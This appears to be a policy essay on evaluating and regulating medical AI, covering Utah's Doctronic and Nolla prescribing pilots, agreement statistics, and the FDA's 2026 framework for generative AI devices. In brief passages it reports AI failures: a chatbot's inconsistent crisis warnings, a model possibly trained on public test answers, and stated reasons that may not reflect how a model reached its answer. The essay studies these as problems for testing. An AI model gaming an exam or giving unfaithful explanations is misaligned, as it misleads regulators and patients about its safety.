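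The state published results from the pilot itself in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. One or other of the two approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages amount to:

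| AI's decision | Doctors' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---:|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who may have wanted the pilot to succeed. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither report gives the number of cases, so the results are hard to interpret. If the 91 per cent came from 100 recommendations, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 84 and 95 per cent, or between 89 and 93 per cent if it came from 1,000.

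The 97 per cent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. That review could raise the figure but never lower it. If another doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first accepted, and had questioned 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have approved only 83 per cent of the AI's recommendations (0.91 × 0.91). The same AI could therefore score 83, 91 or 97 per cent, depending on how the company counts disagreements between doctors.

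State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging because nobody could expect software to agree with doctors much more often than that. The slides also announce an independent evaluation of the pilot.

The Doctronic trial has also produced some direct evidence on safety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that, about three months after the launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. When Doctronic's doctors disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to make the system fail found some potential weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office acknowledged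 that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### Why agreement is not correctness

An agreement rate measures how often a doctor would have made the same decision as the AI, not whether the decision was good for the patient.

A high rate is easy to achieve when most requests are straightforward. Suppose 950 of 1,000 renewals are safe and 50 are not, and doctors notice 30 of the unsafe ones. A program that approved every request would agree with the doctors 97 per cent of the time without catching a single problem. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

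kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A program that approves everything scores 0. In Doctronic's results, the AI and the first doctor agreed in about 85 per cent of all cases, if a request for more information counts as a refusal and an "overly cautious" escalation counts as an approval. They would have agreed in about 61 per cent by chance alone. Kappa is therefore about 0.61, so the AI was clearly doing more than approving everything, but its agreement with doctors was far from perfect.

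A doctor and an AI can also agree because they lack the same information. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered. In its memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists facts that a full health record might contain but a record of prescriptions would not:

- blood tests that show worsening kidney function
- a hospital note saying that a doctor had stopped the drug
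- a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant
- a recent pregnancy

If the patient didn't mention the pregnancy, the AI and the doctor could both approve a drug that might harm the baby, and the case would count as a success.

The office accepted that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats, but it did not recommend that renewals depend on access to health records. This was because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of the people whom the pilot could help most. It proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any decline. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little review. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests,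 and pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

That is a reasonable argument against holding AI to a standard that doctors don't meet. But if doctors often rush ordinary renewals, the AI's agreement with those doctors is weak evidence that it is safe.

Automation bias could also raise the agreement rate. Doctronic could reduce this problem by having doctors make their own decision before they see the AI's. The state could also have evaluators insert deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, 91 per cent agreement could come from an excellent AI or from inattentive doctors.

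The AI may sometimes be right when a doctor disagrees with it. Doctors considered 31 per cent of the escalations overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If some of those escalations were justified, this tuning would make the AI agree with doctors more often but also make it less safe. The state seems aware of this danger, as its office wrote that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

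Patient outcomes would be better evidence than agreement. Researchers could compare people who renew prescriptions through the AI with similar people who renew through a clinic, and count hospital admissions, dangerous drug combinations and missed doses. Patients using the AI could miss fewer doses. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, says failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and he attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Nobody yet knows how many missed doses the pilot prevents.

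### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use. They also argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works, so renewals are not routine paperwork. Without these checks, a patient could spend years on an outdated treatment.

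The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and criticised the board for acting outside a public meeting. They also invited board members to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

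The reply is convincing for phase one, except that it doesn't address the information reviewers lack. It is much weaker for the later phases, in which no doctor would reconsider the treatment before the patient received the drug. The board also compares the AI with what a careful doctor should do at each renewal, while the office's later memo compares it with what busy doctors often do. Both descriptions of doctors may be accurate, and a trial with a comparison group would show whether the difference harms patients.

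On 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026) and its Utah chapter also wrote to the board with concerns about the pilot. They urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

The objections had some effect. The state set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals. It also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, butalbital (an ingredient in a headache medicine) and flecainide (which treats abnormal heart rhythms). Mello had warned in a commentary that companies might significantly change an AI system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

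Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, so the results published in May cover AI renewals that a doctor checked one by one. They can't show how patients fare when a doctor checks later or not at all. The contract's first term ran until October 2026. According to the state's FAQ, which postdates Nolla's approval, the office must decide whether to continue any trial beyond its first term, and the FAQ reports no such decision for Doctronic.

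### Nolla Health and the first prescription

Nolla's AI has to diagnose acne itself, decide how severe it is and choose a treatment, whereas a renewal starts from a doctor's diagnosis. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's pilot was the first AI pilot in the state to cover initial prescriptions, and that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

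The state limited the possible harm by restricting what the AI can prescribe and to whom. It may choose only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any tablets, including hormones and isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Its rules also include *hard stops*, which automatically block a patient or send her to a doctor. They apply to:

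- anyone under 18
- anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding
- people with severe acne, meaning a score above 3.5 on a standard severity scale
- people with organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drugs

These rules are an interpretable safeguard around a system that may otherwise be opaque. Anyone can read the rule about pregnancy, and a tester can check that it works by entering details for a pregnant patient. The state will require similar fixed rules in any future proposal for new prescriptions. But the rules can only act on information the system has, so they won't protect a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant. They also can't establish that the rash is acne, so the diagnosis still depends on the AI's judgment.

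Vohnoutka (2026), in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, describes Utah as the first state to allow this. In stage one, two Utah-licensed physicians must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The AI deals directly with patients, but it does not yet diagnose them autonomously.

Nolla can apply to move to stage two once the AI and the physicians agree at least 95 per cent of the time and the AI has missed no hard stops across hundreds of cases. In stage two, physicians review prescriptions every week, after the AI has issued them. In stage three, they review at least 10 per cent each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

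A numerical pass mark is a big improvement on Doctronic's contract, but the result could depend on how the company counts. Doctronic's AI would have failed a 95 per cent test based on the first doctors' judgments but passed it after the second review. The state should therefore set the counting rule before it sees the results, as the FDA set the thresholds for retinal software in advance.

Nolla also has stricter duties when something goes wrong. It must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. It must also file monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports, and outside evaluators are to examine its decision logs and stress-test its safeguards. Doctronic's original contract requires monthly reports that include complaints and any harm the company learns of, but sets no 24-hour deadline.

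The liability terms have changed too. In its May memo, the office noted that under Doctronic's terms of service, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who had a stroke after a wrong renewal might have faced a legal fight over whether she could recover more than $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, bars the company from the start from disclaiming or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla must also submit its terms to the office before launch. The state also requires companies to carry insurance that covers harm from AI, or to insure themselves.

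### How much an error-free record can show

If a company finds no serious errors in its AI's first few hundred cases, that doesn't rule them out, just as DERM's clean record didn't rule out errors on darker skin. The highest plausible rate of serious errors is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time. For large samples, this is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

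| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors per 100,000 patients |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |

The true rate of serious errors may be much lower, or even zero, but 100 cases without one are too few to rule out a rate of one in 34 patients.

Whether this is good enough depends on the drug. With acne creams, a wrong choice will usually mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and serious errors should be rare whoever prescribes. With blood thinners, even if Doctronic made no serious errors in its 250 prescriptions, its true rate could still be 12 in every 1,000 patients, and some of those patients could die. Doctronic's drug groups all need the same number of prescriptions to leave phase one, but it would make more sense to require many more for the dangerous drugs than for vitamins.

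The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, finding none in 500 cases would be compatible with a rate as high as 1.2 per cent, instead of 0.6. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones. People who sign up early for an AI service may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later patients, and a company may change its model in the meantime.

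The final phase would detect rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error in every 1,000. A monthly review of 10 per cent would have about a 10 per cent chance of including such an error, so reviewers would take about ten months on average to find one. With a 5 per cent sample, the minimum in Doctronic's contract, they would take about 20 months. Complaints and pharmacists' queries might reveal a problem sooner, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may not notice anything wrong at first. Doctors could find more errors with the same work if they reviewed a larger share of the riskiest cases, such as elderly patients on several drugs, and a smaller share of the rest.

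## The US regulator's proposal to test AI as doctors are tested

Utah can waive its own licensing rules, but the FDA decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including software-only devices, anywhere in the United States. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 outlines a way to test generative AI much as doctors are tested, with an exam, then practice under observation, then further checks for as long as the software is in use. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten abilities that the exam might cover, which do not include explaining how the software reached its answer.

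Reasons do matter under an older US rule, but mainly when software advises a doctor.

### The exemption for software that advises doctors

Some software for health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
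- It supports a health professional's decisions, for example by recommending a test.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

A program might qualify if it recommends a blood test to a hospital doctor and shows her the guideline and earlier results behind it, but it would not if it gave the same advice and reasons to a patient. ChestLink and IDx-DR analyse images, so they could not qualify however well their makers explained them.

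A company can avoid FDA regulation if its software gives its reasons to a doctor. If the company removes the doctor, it usually has to show the FDA that the software works. People who argue for waiting would reverse these requirements, accepting unexplained software while a doctor is involved but requiring an explanation before the doctor is removed.

The exemption doesn't require a faithful account of what happened inside a neural network. The FDA's guidance recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's general logic, the data behind it and its test results. A language model that cites the right guideline might therefore give a doctor enough to review, even if the guideline had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The exemption also depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for the software's recommendation, but the experiments on doctors suggest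 that many who can review it would still miss an error.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed this guidance. The 2022 version treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device, because it left the doctor nothing to choose between. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency still considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it. The change may be less risky than it sounds, because participants in the experiment with radiologists and GPT-4 copied the AI's errors more often when they saw a list of five diagnoses than when they saw one.

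### How the FDA might grade risk

The discussion paper concerns generative AI that does count as a device. The FDA would place each function of the software on a grid. One axis is independence, which has the four steps described earlier, from non-directive information to fully autonomous action. The other is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples:

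| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives advice | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Going to an emergency department with chest pain, or changing an insulin dose |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Lenz compares the grid with the standard method for assessing device risk, which considers how likely and how severe harm would be. On this reading, independence stands in for likelihood, because more errors reach the patient with less oversight.

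How much supervision protects patients depends on how many of the software's errors doctors catch. Suppose the software is wrong in 4 per cent of cases. If doctors catch half of the errors, 2 per cent of patients receive a wrong result. If they catch only a tenth, 3.6 per cent do, and the supervised software is hardly safer than it would be alone. The FDA would therefore need evidence of how often doctors catch errors before it treated supervision as a safeguard.

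The FDA is also considering stricter treatment of software for patients. Hall Render notes that the agency raises a similar question about tools that generalists use in place of specialists. The comparison seems right, since a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph is in much the same position as a patient when the software gives its result.

Businesses have objected to the idea that software is riskier just because a patient uses it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose AI models, contrasts two tools for patients in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). One collects information for a future appointment, and the other recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider every step between the software's output and any action taken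 on it, including who reviews the output and how urgent the case is. This is a better way to judge risk than by who uses the software. But the Oxford participants often failed to act on good advice, so a maker that claims its safeguards protect patients should have to test those safeguards with patients.

Under the proposal, the FDA would also count needless referrals as a harm, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to an emergency department. The agency would judge chatbots on whole, realistic conversations, so harmless opening answers would not be enough to pass.

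### Eye screening and acne treatment on the grid

The proposal doesn't cover IDx-DR, because it is not generative AI, but IDx-DR is still a useful test of the grid. It would probably fall on the second of the four steps for independence, because its result directs the clinic to an action without taking one. It would probably fall around the middle for consequences, because a missed case is serious but usually slow to do harm.

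Nolla's acne app is more independent than IDx-DR because it writes prescriptions. It works under supervision as long as two physicians approve each prescription. It becomes close to fully autonomous once physicians review only a tenth of the prescriptions each month, after patients have received them. The stakes are lower than with IDx-DR because the app can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments.

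These placements expose a weakness in the grid. IDx-DR has worked without a doctor's review since 2018, yet it sits on a lower step than the acne app, even while two physicians check everything the app produces. The FDA distinguishes between supervised and unsupervised software only when the software acts, not when it gives advice, although advice is much less dangerous if a doctor checks it before the patient sees it. The FDA could fix this by also recording whether a clinician reviews each case in time to correct a mistake.

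It is also unclear which of the two products would need more evidence. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The agency doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, which is the most important question for many consumer chatbots.

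### The exam

Developers can test retinal software on a representative set of photographs because it answers one question. Nobody can test a chatbot on everything that patients might type. The FDA reasons that medical schools have the same problem, and that they solve it by testing students on a sample of cases and skills. It calls the equivalent for software *benchmarking*, and Innolitics groups the ten abilities as follows:

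| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the permitted task; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculating doses and other quantities; communicating clearly |
| Generalizability | Giving consistent answers when the wording changes; working equally well for different groups of people |
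| Agentic conduct | Planning and carrying out several steps safely |

Testers would examine the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the language model inside it. The device's maker would set the methods and pass marks beforehand, as IDx did for its retinal software. The people grading the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

Several of these tests would look for failures that researchers have already found. A test of consistency might have revealed that ChatGPT Health stopped showing a crisis-line banner when a suicidal man added normal laboratory results. Testers would also look for *premature closure*, or settling on a diagnosis too soon, which was a common failure in Chen and colleagues' audit of heart patients.

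Repetition is important because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model recognises a particular emergency in 90 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it pass. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The FDA would allow another language model to grade the answers if it met the same standard of independence. This would make many repeated tests affordable. But in the audit of heart patients, the language model and the clinicians disagreed most about how harmful a decision was, so doctors should probably still grade the answers that could harm someone.

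A more basic objection is that exams may not work as well for software as for people. A medical student who can recognise a stroke, meningitis and a severe allergic reaction can probably recognise a dangerous asthma attack too. ChatGPT Health recognised the first three every time but often recommended waiting a day or two in the asthma case. One physician thought the asthma case was a poor test, but even if it was, a model's strengths and weaknesses may not follow the pattern that examiners know from people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to test specific tasks and avoid claims of general "competency", which would make a pass count only for the tasks tested.

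A model may also have been trained on the answers to public test questions. Innolitics' author hopes for a common exam so that the FDA can compare products directly. That would be useful, but the examiners would need to keep most questions secret and replace them regularly.

### From the exam to the clinic

The FDA accepts that a good exam result may not predict how a device performs in practice. It therefore proposes a second stage, *clinical confirmation*, with five possible methods:

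1. The maker runs the software on real patients' past data.
2. The software runs in a working clinic, but nobody uses its outputs (shadow deployment).
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the software.
4. Clinicians judge the software's outputs on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Makers of riskier software would have to go further down this list. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

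That is sensible for software that summarises records for a doctor. For software that patients use alone, none of the first four methods tests an essential step, which is what a sick person does at home after reading the answer. Actors can reveal whether a chatbot asks good questions, but they already know which illness they are meant to have. The Oxford team found that simulated patients' results did not match those of real people, although its simulated patients were language models, not actors. The regulator should therefore normally require a prospective study of AI that diagnoses patients directly whenever a mistake could do serious harm.

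Sample size is a problem at every stage. Innolitics reports that the FDA concedes these studies may be too small to measure the usual outcomes of medical trials, such as whether patients recover. The agency has asked for advice on how large they should be.

### An expert panel or the median doctor

The FDA also has to decide what counts as a pass, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) calls one of the big questions in the agency's paper. The agency suggests comparing a device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician, meaning one who is better than half of the profession and worse than the other half.

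The choice could decide whether a product passes. Suppose each doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases and doctors make their mistakes independently. A majority of three doctors would then be right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78 per cent of cases. Software that is right in 75 per cent would beat the median doctor and lose to the panel. In practice the gap would be smaller, because doctors tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

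If a panel's judgments are also used as the correct answers, software can match the panel but can't score higher. In IDx-DR's pivotal trial, the software flagged most of the people with swelling at the centre of the retina, while the expert readers missed most of them. If the readers' opinion had been the only standard, some of the software's correct results would have counted as false alarms. Where a scan, a biopsy or the patient's later health can establish the diagnosis, the FDA should prefer it to a panel's vote.

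The median doctor is a more realistic standard, but how high it is depends on which doctors are included. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is unsure whether to use generalists or specialists. The FDA may also test a device alone or together with a doctor, depending on how people will use it, but a device that diagnoses autonomously has to pass alone.

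The fairest comparison is probably with the care the same patients would otherwise get. Software as good as a median family doctor would be worse for people who could see a specialist, but much better for people who would see nobody. The FDA should also compare how serious the errors are, not only how common they are.

### The place of explanation in the proposal

Explanation plays a small part in the FDA's proposal. According to Hall Render, the FDA identifies limited transparency about the underlying models as one of the risks. The agency's main remedy is a voluntary *master file*, in which the developer of a language model would tell the FDA in confidence about the model's design, training data, known failures and safeguards. Medical device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it.

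This would reduce secrecy only between companies and the regulator, and would do little about opacity. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything.

Whether a device explains its output could also affect its risk rating. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA links a user's ability to judge an output to the older exemption's independent-review condition. A maker might therefore argue that its device is less risky because a specialist can check the reasons it gives. This argument would rarely help the maker of a device for patients.

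The exam might even penalise some explanations. Under communication, testers would look for automation bias, among other things. If a chatbot's reasons made people more likely to accept wrong advice, as explanations have done in several experiments, that could count against the chatbot.

None of the ten abilities covers whether an AI's stated reasons are the ones that led to its answer. The FDA could add the planted-cue test to check this before anyone solves the opacity problem. The proposed tests of different wordings and patient groups would already show whether such cues affect the answer. For most purposes that is more urgent to know, but a product marketed on its reasoning should also have to pass the planted-cue test.

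### Less evidence before sale, more checks afterwards

The paper's most consequential idea may be that the FDA would accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if its maker monitored it closely afterwards. Innolitics' author strongly favours this. He argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company that has no income yet, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies obtain FDA clearance, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the argument is reasonable, because a study in 2026 can't show how a device will work after its language model changes in 2027.

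The danger is that many patients may use a faulty device before anyone finds the fault:

serious errors before the fix = patients per month × rate of serious errors × months until the fix

Suppose 100,000 people a month use a chatbot that makes a serious error in one case in 2,000, or 50 a month (all figures are invented). If monitoring leads to a fix after three months, 150 people will have been given a serious error. Suppose also that the chatbot prevents 20 serious harms a month among people who would otherwise get no care, and that a trial to find the fault would have delayed its sale by a year. In that year the chatbot would have prevented 240 serious harms, so selling it early was better. But if the fix had taken longer than about five months, waiting for the trial would have been better.

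Early sale is therefore defensible only if monitors find faults quickly. The FDA could also make it much safer by limiting the number of users at first. With 5,000 patients a month instead of 100,000, the same fault would cause seven or eight serious errors in three months, although monitors would also have fewer cases from which to detect it.

The FDA mentions three ways of monitoring, and each would miss some problems. The maker could repeat the exam regularly, which would detect a change in the software but not a change in the patients. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, but they would not see a symptom that the patient forgot to mention. The maker could also watch for *drift*, a gradual change in performance, to learn when to investigate, but this would not necessarily show what went wrong. Someone would still have to find out what happened to the people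 the software had reassured, as with the patients DERM clears of skin cancer.

The FDA has considered such a trade-off before. Lenz says that existing guidance allows the FDA to settle some questions about effectiveness with data collected after a product goes on sale, but that the FDA has been reluctant to do so in practice.

Updates make monitoring harder because a device's maker may not control the language model inside it, and the model's developer could change it without notice. The FDA suggests repeating the original exam after each change and comparing the scores. Makers can also agree on some changes with the agency in advance, but Hall Render doubts that anyone can fully specify how a generative system will change. A contract that stops the supplier from replacing the model without warning may protect patients better than retesting or advance agreement.

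### Responses to the consultation

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Organisations that provide care, which are especially concerned about who is accountable, are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

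Holding the developer liable is fair where a doctor can't check the result, as with IDx-DR, whose developer already accepts liability. But a developer can't prevent a clinic's own mistakes, so the rules would need to distinguish them from the system's errors, and developers would need to keep records that show which had occurred.

The Chamber supports the two-axis grid in principle but wants clearer criteria and worked examples. It worries that if small differences in a product's position on the grid led to very different rules, companies would design products to stay just inside a boundary instead of making them safer. It also doesn't want the grid to automatically determine which approval process a device must go through. The AMA has also called for risk-based oversight, so matching the evidence required to the risk has support from both doctors and business.

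An older disagreement concerns whether the FDA needs new powers. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its approval processes. The FDA's paper leaves the legal question open.

Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products. Elsewhere, a UK commission made recommendations on similar questions in September 2026, and Abu Dhabi issued a framework in October.

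### What the FDA has cleared so far

In one of those individual decisions, on 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an assistant that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin within limits that a doctor sets. The FDA used its process for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

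An invented example shows why this design matters. A doctor might set these rules for a patient who takes 20 units of insulin a day:

- If her morning blood sugar is above 130 for three days, add 2 units.
- If it falls below 70, subtract 4 units and alert the clinic.
- Never go above 40 units.

The patient tells the assistant that her readings were 150, 160 and 155. The language model turns her words into numbers, and the protocol raises the dose to 22 units. Anyone can read the rules and see why the dose changed. The model can't invent a dose of 60 units, because the protocol would not allow it.

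The opaque part can still cause harm. If the model recorded a reading of 65 as 165, the protocol might raise the dose when it should lower it. A complete explanation of the protocol would not reveal the mistake, but reading the number back to the patient or taking it directly from her glucose meter might.

UpDoc shows that a company can use a language model in a high-consequence task without first explaining the model, if the model doesn't make the risky decision. The doctor sets limits beforehand instead of reviewing the results afterwards. This works for insulin because doctors can write good rules for adjusting it. Such rules would be much harder to write for finding the cause of a headache, so UpDoc's clearance is weak support for a chatbot that diagnoses any complaint.

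After the discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, though it may not have counted a product whose language model only handles the conversation. Either way, the FDA has very little experience with the open-ended systems that its proposal is mainly about.

### A licence for software, and a pilot without authorisation

Eric Bressman and colleagues take the comparison with doctors further by proposing a clinical licence for AI. Software would have to pass tests, work under supervision at first and stay within a defined scope of practice. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper cites a licensing framework that Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel helped to write.

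The FDA normally authorises a product for a stated use. A licence would suit software that can take on many tasks, because a licensing body could approve a few tasks first and add others as evidence accumulated. It could also suspend the software after a serious error, much as a medical board can suspend a doctor. Utah's pilots already resemble this, since they cover a limited list of drugs and reduce supervision at each stage.

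The analogy with doctors fails in three ways. A medical board can suspend one careless doctor while the others keep working, but suspending one program might leave thousands of patients without care on the same day. Software may also become a different model after passing its exam, while a doctor remains much the same person. Finally, doctors have a strong reason to be careful because losing their licence means losing their living. That threat doesn't work on software, so its licence would need to come with penalties for the company.

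The AMA rejects the idea behind the proposal and distinguishes firmly between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. A practical argument for this distinction is that a patient who hears that software is "licensed" may assume it can do everything a licensed doctor can.

The FDA is meanwhile trying a version of early access. In December 2025, it announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices that treat conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. The agency may choose not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while selected companies collect data on how patients fare. It planned to take up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and to limit the pilot to care under a new Medicare payment programme.

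TEMPO limits the number of companies, and its patients are already in a programme that tracks their health. Any early release of diagnostic software should copy both features, although TEMPO is not specifically about AI or diagnosis. They make harm more likely to be detected than it would be with an app that anyone can download. TEMPO could still miss rare errors, and the FDA would learn little about the devices' benefits unless it also followed similar patients who did not use them.
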